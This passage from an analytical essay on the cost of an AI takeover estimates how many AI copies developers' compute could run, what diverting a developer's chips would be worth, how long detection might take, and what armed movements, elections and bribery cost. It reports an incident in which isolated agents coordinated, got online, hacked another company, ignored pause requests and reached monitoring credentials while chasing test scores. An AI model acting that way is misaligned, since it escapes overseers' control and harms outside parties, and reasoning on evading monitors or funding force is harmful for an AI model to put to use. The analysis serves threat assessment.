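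The assumption about training matters more. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10³⁰ operations would take 32 million of them a year at full speed. At $2.74 an hour each, the rent would be about $760 billion. Dean estimates that the world's AI chips in 2026 are equivalent to 40 million H100s. Karnofsky was writing about 2036, but even for that year, he says, 10³⁰ operations is ten times the central estimate of available computing power in the report he relied on.

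Dean expects the largest training run up to early 2027 to take 2 × 10²⁸ operations. With that figure, Karnofsky's division gives about 6 million copies for a year, which is still an enormous workforce but only a fiftieth of Karnofsky's estimate.

Epoch AI reached a similar number by another method. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models in 2025 and that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then needed to know how many tokens equal a day of human work, and tried two answers:

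- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. This gives 80 million workers.
- GPT-5 needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do eight hours' worth of METR's tasks. This gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

Combining the two, Epoch AI arrived at 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It also tried dividing OpenAI's computing power by the 10¹⁵ operations a second that a human brain is sometimes said to perform, which gives only about 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times as many.)

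The top of Epoch AI's interval matches Karnofsky's 300 million, but this only weakly supports his figure. Epoch AI counts people who work eight hours a day, while his copies work around the clock, so its 7 million workers equal about 2.3 million of his copies.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the machines used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Taken literally, that is equivalent to at least tens of millions of people. He adds that slow responses from the physical world or from the software a copy uses may keep the copy from working at full speed.

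| Estimate | Machines | Number | What is being counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | Those used for a training run of 10³⁰ operations | About 300 million | Human-level copies, running for a year |
| Epoch AI | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) | People working eight hours a day |
| Dean, early 2027 | 400,000 H100-equivalents of processing power | 300,000 | Copies writing 230 tokens a second |
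| Amodei | Those used to train a powerful model | Millions | Copies at 10 to 100 times human speed |

Dean's number looks small partly because it covers only the 6 percent of computing power that he expects the company to use for running AI researchers. His copies are also fast, and by Epoch AI's token counts they would do the work of 250,000 to 2.5 million people working around the clock.

Based on the later estimates, my guess is that one leading developer could run a few million human-equivalents in 2026 or 2027, on tasks that its AI can do. If hard tasks take ten times as many tokens, the number drops to a few hundred thousand. Running several hundred million would take far more computing power than any one company has.

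An AI that had to rent its chips could run far fewer copies. If the computing power for an hour of human work costs between $1.30 and $13, then $100 million a year would pay for roughly 900 to 9,000 human-equivalents. That could be plenty for a route that depends on theft or persuasion, but it would be very few for one that depends on outnumbering people, as Karnofsky's does.

### Whether copies can pay their own rent

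An AI might start by renting hardware for only a few copies. According to Cold Takes, human-level AIs would earn money and use it to rent more hardware, which could quickly bring their number into the billions. If an hour of work costs $10 to produce and sells for $50, each copy earns enough to pay for itself and four more.

Competitors with equally good models would probably undercut the AI's prices, and they would also want the same chips. SemiAnalysis argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, chip rents could rise a lot before customers cut back. The AI would then be bidding against companies with the same margins and better credit.

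If the AI's copies could do valuable work that no other model could, it could charge more than its competitors and outbid them for chips until other models caught up.

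## Computing power an AI could use without paying

An AI working inside the company that built it runs on machines the company already pays for. If the AI diverted some of that computing power to its own ends, the company would bear the cost. This access doesn't increase K, the money an AI can spend, but it lowers C, the cost of a route, because the AI doesn't have to rent that computing power.

### Who pays for an AI at work

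AI developers do much of their research and engineering with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic published in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic also judged that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

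The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one such project, from April 2026. Anthropic gave nine Claude agents a problem in AI safety and left them to propose hypotheses, run experiments and share what they found. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour, without needing any money of their own. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap the project targeted, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The AI in the invented example could have paid for five projects of this size with its $100,000.

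Renting enough chips for 30,000 agents would cost between $340 million and $3.4 billion a year, if each agent did the work of one person around the clock and the chips rented for $1.30 to $13 per hour of human work done. This estimate is rough because Anthropic counted the agents, not how much work each one did.

Developers are likely to give agents more computing power for ordinary commercial reasons. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He added that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

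### How much computing power developers have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and running their products.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
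| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The OpenAI figure has the best support. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this using the mix that Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives a separate estimate, made by dividing the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by the going rents for chips. That estimate is 1.64 million, only 6 percent lower.

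The figure for Anthropic is less certain because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, possibly because Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI had to guess how the parent companies divide their chips between these laboratories and other work, such as choosing advertisements.

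These stocks have grown since. OpenAI's rose about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, and the company has committed to spending around $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Because newer chips do more work per watt, Epoch AI infers that the two companies' computing power would roughly quadruple again, which would bring OpenAI to about 7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year.

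At the more efficient rate from Dean's figures, the computing power OpenAI had in December 2025 could run between 540,000 and 5.4 million human-equivalents. An AI could hardly take all of it in secret, because about half was serving OpenAI's roughly one billion customers, but it might be able to take a small share.

### What 1 percent is worth

One percent of OpenAI's stock is about 17,400 chips. The rent an AI would save by using them is:

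yearly value = number of chips × 8,760 hours × rent per chip-hour

At $2 to $6 an hour per H100, which covers most rents quoted for 2026, this computing power is worth roughly $305 million to $916 million a year. Epoch AI's uncertainty about the size of the stock of computing power widens the range to between $219 million and $1.15 billion. One percent of Anthropic's computing power would be worth $208 million to $625 million a year.

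The developer loses less than this, because it pays less for its chips than a small customer would. Epoch AI cites long-term contracts from August 2025 at $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour. At those prices, 1 percent of OpenAI's chips cost $198 million to $244 million a year. Google may pay less than $1 an hour for the chips it designs and owns. An AI inside a developer benefits from the developer's contracts and credit record.

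However, the AI could not use $305 million of computing power to pay a bribe or buy a factory unless it first used the chips to do something that people would pay for. The figure is also more than the AI would save if its plan required fewer than 17,400 chips.

The 17,400 chips could run enough AIs to do the work of about 5,400 to 54,000 people, or perhaps a tenth as many on hard tasks. A group that size could do a great deal of research, hacking or persuasion, but it would be far smaller than the several hundred million copies in Karnofsky's scenario.

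Whether anyone would notice the loss depends partly on what the chips were supposed to be doing. OpenAI used about half of its computing power, or 900,000 H100-equivalents, for research and development in 2025, and 17,400 chips would be about 2 percent of that half. Epoch AI estimates that most research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Unexplained work is presumably harder to spot among many experiments than in one large run that engineers watch closely.

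Developers keep some account of where their computing power goes. Anthropic calculated that in one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. An unexplained 1 percent would be a sixth of the amount used for safety, so a count like this might reveal it. But the count would not reveal work that looked like ordinary research.

The AI might not need to take any machines away from their assigned work. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents spent 1 percent of its effort on another project, that would equal 300 agents working on it full-time. The AIs in the Cold Takes scenario use their company's servers in a similar way. The agents would have to coordinate, though, and until recently it was unclear whether they would if their developer had kept them apart.

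### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI coordinated without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have, but intended them to work in isolation, without internet access. The agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

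About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated formed large teams, and 700 of them worked together on the attack, according to Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra, one of three investigators for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

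OpenAI had given each agent computing power for its own test. By communicating, the agents pooled the computing power of their separate runs, divided up the work and continued from where others had stopped. Some abandoned their own tasks to collect information and access that might help the group. They did not need to buy anything, because OpenAI was paying for the machines they ran on. They also broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face and to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

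Renting the computing power for the same work could have cost about $3.3 million. This assumes that all 1,200 agents ran continuously from 8 July, when they restored their means of communication, until 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the tests. They would then have run for a total of about 317,000 hours, at the $10.50 per copy-hour implied by Dean's figures. The true amount could be quite different, since Dean's price is for an imaginary model and many of the agents probably ran for less time.

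OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour mainly to attempts to cheat on the tests, and they do not seem to have been trying to take over anything. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93 percent were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but some wrongly believed that the scoring required more and kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. The agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

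Even so, the incident matters for the cost of a takeover because hundreds of agents, without a budget, used a company's computing power for something nobody at the company had chosen. An AI with more ambitious goals could benefit from the same kind of access, but it would have to keep that access long enough to achieve them, and it would have a stronger reason than these agents to avoid attention.

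### How long the access would last

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. It also acknowledged that its agreements let a company leave the study silently before approving the release of its information, so the study was not a strong test of the industry's openness.

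A developer can withdraw computing power from an AI much more easily than it can take money out of someone else's bank account. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests, locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its largest training runs. A misaligned AI that depended entirely on its developer's chips could lose all of them this way.

But OpenAI did not connect the activity on its network to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent communicating without permission and noticed that some agents were getting online. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, the company opened a security investigation after a service failed. The people leading it did not know the significance of the agents' messages, so they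 repaired the service and resumed testing.

From the alert on 27 June to that discovery took 23 days. Over the same period, 1 percent of OpenAI's chips would have been worth $19 million to $58 million in rent. More generally, suppose that the developer has a fixed chance p each week of discovering a diversion and ending it. The diversion then lasts 1/p weeks on average, so its expected value is the weekly value divided by p. For 1 percent of OpenAI's chips, the weekly value is about $5.9 million to $17.6 million:

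| Chance of discovery each week | Average duration | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 weeks | $59 million to $176 million |
| 50 percent | 2 weeks | $12 million to $35 million |

A larger diversion of computing power would be worth more each week but would probably be easier to discover, so the AI might gain little by taking more.

Logging gives the developer a chance to detect an AI's unauthorized use of computing power. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it takes effect. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what the agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic checks and sends around 50 of the most serious cases to people.

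These numbers show that Anthropic watches its agents closely, but they don't measure how many harmful actions the monitors miss. People see only one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. A working monitor can also fail to prevent harm, as when OpenAI's staff received the alert in June and let the test continue. And an AI may be able to interfere with the monitor. Axios reports that the agents at OpenAI could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

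Records that nobody reads in time can still be useful afterwards. OpenAI and the outside investigators used the agents' messages and written reasoning to reconstruct what the agents had done and why. An AI whose plan took months would risk leaving records that exposed its methods and any human helpers, if people were still able to read them.

Stopping an AI also hurts its developer, so the developer may hesitate. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on computing in 2026, leaving all of it idle for a week would waste about $1 billion. A developer that relies on AI for a quarter of its research would lose that work too. As in Thompson's model of theft, the threat to cut off the AI restrains it only if the developer would accept the loss. OpenAI did accept delays after the incident, but by then the agents had attacked another company and the news was public.

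Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so they could turn off the machines even if an AI had deceived or captured its developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power.

However, this arrangement may leave a developer unable to shut down every copy of its model by itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may have no operational control over those machines. The computing power Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models this way could have been up to a quarter as large as OpenAI's own. Shutting down all copies quickly could therefore require several companies to agree that the danger was real.

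How much these limits matter depends on when a route needs the computing power. An AI might do all its planning, research and persuasion on its developer's chips before anyone objected, and so never have to pay rent. But if a route needs many copies to keep working after the developer has turned against them, the AI would need chips that neither the developer nor the cloud companies could or would switch off. Unless it could steal these chips or borrow them from an ally, it would have to pay for them, and replacing even 1 percent of OpenAI's computing power would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

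## What it costs to pay people and sustain an armed movement

Copies of an AI can plan, write and hack from any chips they can reach. But without capable robots, the AI would need people for physical work such as guarding buildings and driving lorries, and it would usually have to pay them. Its largest such expense would be an armed force. Governments, companies and insurgents have paid for armed forces, and some of the prices are public.

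### Wages

Skilled civilians are expensive but easy to hire. A software engineer costs $100,000 to $200,000 for a year of full-time work, at the rate of $50 to $100 an hour used earlier.

Armed guards from a Western company can cost much more. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Additional Information about Blackwater USA* (2007), the American firm Blackwater, which protected American diplomats in Iraq, charged the government $1,222 a day for each guard, or $445,000 a year, more than six times the cost of an equivalent soldier. That comparison is based on an army sergeant, whose pay, housing and subsistence came to between $140 and $190 a day, according to the Center for American Progress.

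Comparing a contractor's price with a soldier's pay makes soldiers look cheaper than they are, because an army has many other costs. The US Government Accountability Office cites a study in which army units cost about 90 percent more than a contractor for logistics work over 20 years. But an AI has no army, so it would have to pay the contractor's price.

The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, paid less. Its advertisements, in over a dozen languages, offered almost $3,000 a month, according to CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University.

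Insurgents cost even less, though sources disagree about their pay. CNN (2016) cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that fighters for Islamic State, which seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, earned $400 to $1,200 a month. In *Foundations of the Islamic State*, Johnston, Shapiro and colleagues (2016) find a lower figure more believable, citing evidence broadcast by the BBC that a local fighter received $65 a month, plus $43 for a wife and $22 for each child.

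Their reason is that the lower figure fits the payrolls that American and Iraqi forces captured from the group's predecessors. The Dish's *Accounting For The Caliphate* (2014) quotes Howard Shatz, an economist who studied those records, as saying that basic pay in Iraq's Anbar province was $491 a year in 2005 and 2006. The payrolls are good evidence for those years, but Johnston and colleagues say they are very uncertain about what the group paid after 2014.

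| Type of worker | Yearly pay or price | 100 people | 10,000 people | 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwater guard, as billed | $445,000 | $45 million | $4.5 billion | $45 billion |
| Software engineer | $100,000 to $200,000 | $10 million to $20 million | $1 billion to $2 billion | $10 billion to $20 billion |
| Wagner recruit, as advertised | $36,000 | $3.6 million | $360 million | $3.6 billion |
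| Islamic State fighter, high estimate | $4,800 to $14,400 | $480,000 to $1.4 million | $48 million to $144 million | $480 million to $1.4 billion |
| Islamic State fighter, low estimate, unmarried | $780 | $78,000 | $7.8 million | $78 million |

With $100,000, the AI in the invented example could hire one Blackwater guard for less than three months, or 128 insurgents for a year at the lowest rate in the table. But Islamic State paid that rate to people who wanted to fight for it, and they might not have worked for anyone else for the same pay.

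### Equipment, injuries and deaths

Hiring armed people costs much more than their wages. HeraldNet's *Private security is pricey* describes a contract under which Blackwater's guards received an average of $600 a day. Blackwater charged another company, Regency, between $815 and $1,075, and Regency charged its customer an average of $1,100. The customer paid 83 percent more than the guards received, and the difference had to cover weapons, ammunition and basic equipment as well as both companies' overheads and profits.

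Wagner's largest expense may have been its casualties. In June 2023, Vladimir Putin said the Russian state had paid Wagner 86.3 billion rubles for wages and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023, and 110.2 billion for insurance, as Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget* reported. Janes (2023) converts these sums to nearly $1 billion and $1.22 billion.

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *White House* (2023) reports an American estimate that over 30,000 Wagner fighters had been killed or injured in Ukraine by February 2023, including about 9,000 deaths. If all the insurance money went to casualties, that was at most about $41,000 per casualty. Islamic State's predecessor had a cheaper version of the same benefit. It planned to keep paying the families of members who were captured or killed, so losing members did not reduce its costs.

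In both companies, the total cost was roughly twice the wages. At that ratio, 10,000 people at Wagner's advertised rate would cost about $720 million a year. The true figure may be higher, because Putin's figures do not list weapons, or lower, because PBS reported an American estimate that Wagner was spending $100 million a month on 50,000 people, which is $24,000 a year each.

Doubling the wage would underestimate what it costs to keep the lowest-paid insurgents in the field, because food and ammunition do not get cheaper when fighters are paid less. Dividing a movement's total income by its number of fighters gives a better estimate.

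### What two insurgencies earned and won

ICSR's *Caliphate in Decline* (2017) estimates that Islamic State took in up to $1.9 billion in 2014. That September, the CIA estimated that the group had 20,000 to 31,500 fighters. The UN Security Council's *Twelfth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2021) puts the Taliban's income at $300 million to $1.6 billion a year and their strength at 58,000 to 100,000 fighters.

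| | Islamic State, 2014 | Taliban, 2020 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | Up to $1.9 billion | $300 million to $1.6 billion |
| Fighters | 20,000 to 31,500 | 58,000 to 100,000 |
| Income per fighter | Up to $60,000 to $95,000 | $3,000 to $28,000 |
| Territory | Large parts of Iraq and Syria, including Mosul | Held or contested 50 to 70 percent of Afghanistan outside the cities |
| Outcome | Lost its last territory in 2019 | Took the whole country in August 2021 |

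The low end of the Taliban's range is hard to believe. The same report cites estimates that the Taliban earned about $460 million from opium and $464 million from mining in 2020. If both are right, these two sources alone brought in about $924 million, or between $9,000 and $16,000 per fighter.

Islamic State's figure is uncertain too, because other estimates of its size during 2014 and 2015 ranged from 9,000 to 200,000. It also had to spend some of its income on running a state. It lost even though it probably still had more money per fighter than the Taliban.

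Gateway House, an Indian research institute, puts American spending on the war in Afghanistan at $2.3 trillion over 20 years. That averages $115 billion a year, about 70 times the highest estimate of the Taliban's annual income.

A movement can also win from a much smaller start. Fidel Castro landed in Cuba with 81 companions in December 1956, and although government forces soon killed or captured most of them, he took power just over two years later. By contrast, the FARC in Colombia drew on the cocaine trade for decades and then disarmed under a peace agreement reached in 2016. The Tamil Tigers governed part of Sri Lanka until the army destroyed them in 2009.

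### Why the money often came after control

Much of Islamic State's 2014 revenue of up to $1.9 billion came from its conquests, so the total is not what those conquests cost. According to NDTV, looting supplied 52 percent of the group's revenue that year, which would be up to about $1 billion. WSVN, an American television station, describes the group capturing banks, oil wells and entire warehouses of weapons. The group could use what it found in a city to pay for its next attack, but not for taking that city.

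When Islamic State's advance stalled in 2015, looting fell to 20 percent of its revenue. *The IS Economy* puts the group's income in mid-2015 at about $80 million a month, with half from taxes and confiscation and 43 percent from oil. These sources also depended on holding land. By November 2016, the group had lost 62 percent of its peak territory in Iraq and 30 percent in Syria. ICSR estimates that its revenue for that year was at most $870 million, less than half the 2014 figure.

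The Taliban's income seems to have grown with their territory. Augen geradeaus!'s *Taliban-Einnahmen* (2012) quotes a UN estimate that they raised about $400 million in the year to March 2012. The Express Tribune reports that only about $100 million of this came from opium. By 2020 the estimate for opium alone was higher than the 2012 total. The two estimates may be based on different methods, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But the UN Security Council report also describes the Taliban using newly won territory to extort money from road builders, telephone companies and drivers. They controlled 280 of Afghanistan's 709 mining zones, almost as many as the government.

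A movement can raise some money before it governs anywhere. The United Nations (2015) attributed the Taliban's revenue to their ability to use violence in any part of the country. Islamic State's predecessor funded itself largely through crime while its enemies held the cities. Such a group first needs enough force to make its threats believable, and the money it raises through those threats then helps pay for more force.

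For an AI, the relevant cost, C, is therefore what it would have to spend before the movement could support itself. Suppose that 1,000 fighters cost $10,000 each a year, and that their revenue rises steadily from zero until it covers their costs after three years. They would spend $30 million over those three years and raise half of it themselves, and a sponsor would have to provide the other $15 million. This example is invented, but it illustrates how a movement that later earns hundreds of millions of dollars might need only a small fraction of that from outside.

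Some armed forces never become self-funding. The Russian state says it fully funded Wagner, Hezbollah built itself up in Lebanon largely with Iranian money, and the Afghan government's army depended on foreign aid until it collapsed. An AI that created a force like these would have to keep paying for it.

### What the movements did not buy

Islamic State's low wages were partly deliberate. Johnston and colleagues conclude that its predecessor set pay to attract true believers and keep out opportunists. People who can earn more elsewhere have little reason to join for the money, so those who do join are more likely to care about the cause and may stay when the money runs out. RAND's *Declassified Documents Provide Insight into Origins of the Islamic State* (2016) notes that the group missed or delayed salaries when under great pressure, yet survived to take Mosul a few years later.

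Higher pay did not make Wagner's troops loyal. They mutinied against Russia's military leadership in June 2023, after a year in which the state had given the company about $2.2 billion for wages and insurance. Wagner also needed the state's help to recruit. The United States estimated that 40,000 of Wagner's 50,000 people in Ukraine were convicts, whom a private employer could not have released from prison.

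Local people also knew things that outsiders did not. In Islamic State's predecessor, Iraqis held most of the intelligence and security posts, where local knowledge mattered most, while foreigners made up most of the suicide bombers. American troops, Iraqi forces and Sunni militias drove the group out of most of Iraq, but it kept a network around Mosul. The civil war in Syria then allowed it to expand there.

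The weakness of their opponents may have mattered most to the success of Islamic State and the Taliban. The Iraqi army retreated from Mosul in June 2014, and some of the tribal organisations that had fought Islamic State in 2006 supported it after the government cracked down on protests in Anbar. The Afghan government had about 308,000 soldiers and police in February 2021, three to five times as many as the Taliban had fighters. But its forces relied on foreign money, technical help and air strikes, and the country fell as the Americans left. Islamic State, by contrast, soon had to fight Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian forces while American aircraft bombed its oil fields.

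### Whether an AI could supply what money did not

An AI could probably help most with administration. By 2008, Islamic State's predecessor lacked the administrators it wanted in about 30 percent of its districts. Copies of an AI could keep accounts and assign people to jobs for a few dollars per hour of human work, by the estimates given earlier. They could also learn about a place by questioning residents, though they would still need to know whom to believe. But keeping good records can expose a secret organisation. Johnston and colleagues could reconstruct 9,271 salary payments because the group had written them down and its enemies had captured the files.

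The AI would have more trouble giving fighters a cause to believe in. Few people would knowingly risk their lives to put an AI in charge, so it would have to invent a human leader or support a movement that already had its own cause. Supporting an existing movement looks cheaper, because it would already have believers, local knowledge and perhaps weapons. But its members would be fighting for their own aims, and if they took over a country, the AI might gain nothing.

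Paying fighters would give the AI some influence over them, but it could lose this influence as the movement succeeded, because fighters who can tax a road or a mine no longer need a distant sponsor. The Taliban's leaders had a similar problem with commanders who built forces personally loyal to them and at times failed to send troops to operations in which many were likely to die. The movement's leader banned such groups in February 2021. According to Johnston and colleagues, Islamic State preferred to raise money locally because this gave it the most control over its own affairs. To keep its influence over a movement, an AI would need to provide something the members could not replace, such as intelligence about their enemies.

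An AI could look for governments already close to collapse, or try to weaken one through bribery. It could also wait longer than a human leader if nobody discovered it. But even the Taliban's victory gave them only one poor country, which is far short of a takeover.

### Movements that left no accounts

The cases with good figures are a biased sample, because researchers study the movements that lasted long enough to keep payrolls or hold cities, and many others presumably ended after a few arrests. Castro's success is therefore weak evidence that another group of 82 people would succeed. If each attempt costs $15 million and has a 1 percent chance of success, a sponsor would spend $1.5 billion on average to get one success, even though the successful attempt itself cost only $15 million.

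On the other hand, averaging the incomes of the best-documented movements would exaggerate the cost of starting one. Revenue grows with territory, so these movements were already rich when outsiders began to estimate their incomes. The published figures therefore give a fair idea of what it costs to maintain tens of thousands of fighters (between tens of millions and a few billion dollars a year), but a much poorer idea of how much an AI would have to spend for them to win.

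## What money buys in politics, bribery and covert regime change

An armed movement is a costly way to gain power over a country that already has a working government. An AI might prefer to work through that government. It could pay for campaigns to sway voters and legislators, bribe officials to make particular decisions, or fund efforts to replace the government with a friendlier one.

### What election spending achieves

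Spending on American elections is the best publicly documented. PBS's *The cost of this election* (2024) puts the cost of the 2024 federal elections at $15.9 billion, including $5.5 billion for the presidency. The figures come from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. WENY (2024) reports a later OpenSecrets estimate of $15.5 billion.

By 20 October 2026, AI groups on both sides of the debate over regulation had spent about $78.5 million on candidates for federal office, according to a CNBC count cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. That is about half of 1 percent of what the 2024 elections cost. Leading the Future, which wants a single, lighter set of national rules for AI, is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's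 president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First Action, which wants stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written AI safety rules, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost 39 percent to 35, even though the AI groups supporting him spent nearly twice as much as those opposing him.

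One race is weak evidence, because donors may spend most on candidates who are already in trouble. But Leading the Future also did badly in November. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to WIRED reporting cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Most of its money had gone to candidates expected to win anyway. A Republican senator in South Carolina lost with 46.5 percent of the vote after the network spent over $2 million to help her.

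Money may also work as a threat. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told WIRED that the super PAC was trying to frighten legislators away from AI regulation altogether. If a legislator drops a bill for fear of a $10 million campaign, the donor spends nothing, and the influence won't appear in any spending record. The threat depends on a reputation for winning, though, which the 2026 results probably damaged.

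### Why people do not spend more

Donors spend far less on politics than they would if money reliably bought policy. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) compared the roughly $3 billion that candidates, parties and groups spent on the 2000 elections with a federal budget of nearly $2 trillion. Most of the money came from individuals giving small sums, and most companies gave less than the law allowed. In the earlier research they reviewed on how legislators vote, about three quarters of the results showed no significant effect of contributions. They concluded that people give mostly because they enjoy taking part in politics.

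Experiments also suggest that campaign spending sways few voters. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomised experiments on political advertisements and found small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments, and their best estimate was that campaign contact has no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Campaigns had more effect in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels. This may be partly why about 74 percent of the AI groups' spending in 2026 went to primaries.

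These studies measure the effect of one more advertisement or contribution in contests where both sides already spend heavily. Money might do more on a question that nobody else is paying attention to, such as a technical rule about data centres. Even then, an AI would only be buying a somewhat better chance of a favourable rule, which falls far short of taking control.

Hiding the source of political money is easier than making it effective. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted $1.9 billion in the 2024 federal races from groups that do not disclose their donors. An AI would still need a person or company to make the donation, but the public might never learn who that was.

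### The prices in Peru

Bribery can buy much more than campaign spending can. In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of Peru's secret police, ran the country in the name of President Alberto Fujimori. He bribed judges, politicians and the press, and kept receipts, written contracts and videotapes. McMillan and Zoido used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

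| What Montesinos bought | Typical monthly price | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| A majority in Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 per member | Less than $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 for a senior judge | About $250,000 (a guess from incomplete records) |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for each of the three largest | More than $3 million |

Montesinos spent a total of about $43 million a year, or roughly $80 million at today's prices, to get a majority in Congress, friendly courts and control of the television news. That is close to what the AI groups spent on candidates in 2026.

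Television cost so much more partly because its owners were richer than judges, but McMillan and Zoido put more weight on bargaining power. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed ten more votes. He bought twelve members, plus five who stayed in their own parties as informants. He had 69 opposition members to approach, so if one asked too much, he could go to another. Likewise, he needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges to decide a case. With television he had to buy every widely watched channel, because a single independent one could expose him. Each owner could therefore hold out for a large share of what the whole scheme was worth.

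McMillan and Zoido also argue that the press matters more than the other checks on a government. They claim that the scheme was worth something to Montesinos if he controlled only the media, more if he also controlled the judiciary, and nothing if he controlled only the judiciary. Citizens can bring down a government only if enough of them act together, and each is more willing to act after seeing the evidence on television and knowing that everyone else has seen it too.

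An AI's bargaining power when bribing insiders depends on how many of them it needs. If any one of ten engineers can hand over a system, the AI can bribe whoever asks for the least, and competition among them keeps the price low. If all ten must agree, each can demand a great deal, and one honest engineer can stop the plan no matter how much the AI offers.

Montesinos could not buy everyone. Baruch Ivcher, who owned the second-largest channel, said he had turned down $19 million. The government then stripped him of his citizenship, so he could no longer legally own a television station, and a compliant judge gave control of the channel to other shareholders. An AI without a government behind it could not have taken the channel this way.

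The money also came from the state. By 2000 Montesinos could spend about $1.1 million a month of secret police funds without explanation, and other government agencies passed him about $750,000 more. He also took kickbacks from state contracts and arms deals. Much of what he offered wasn't cash and isn't counted in his payments, such as promotions, government advertising and help with lawsuits. The price list therefore shows what bribes cost someone who already controlled a state, and an outsider would probably have had to pay more.

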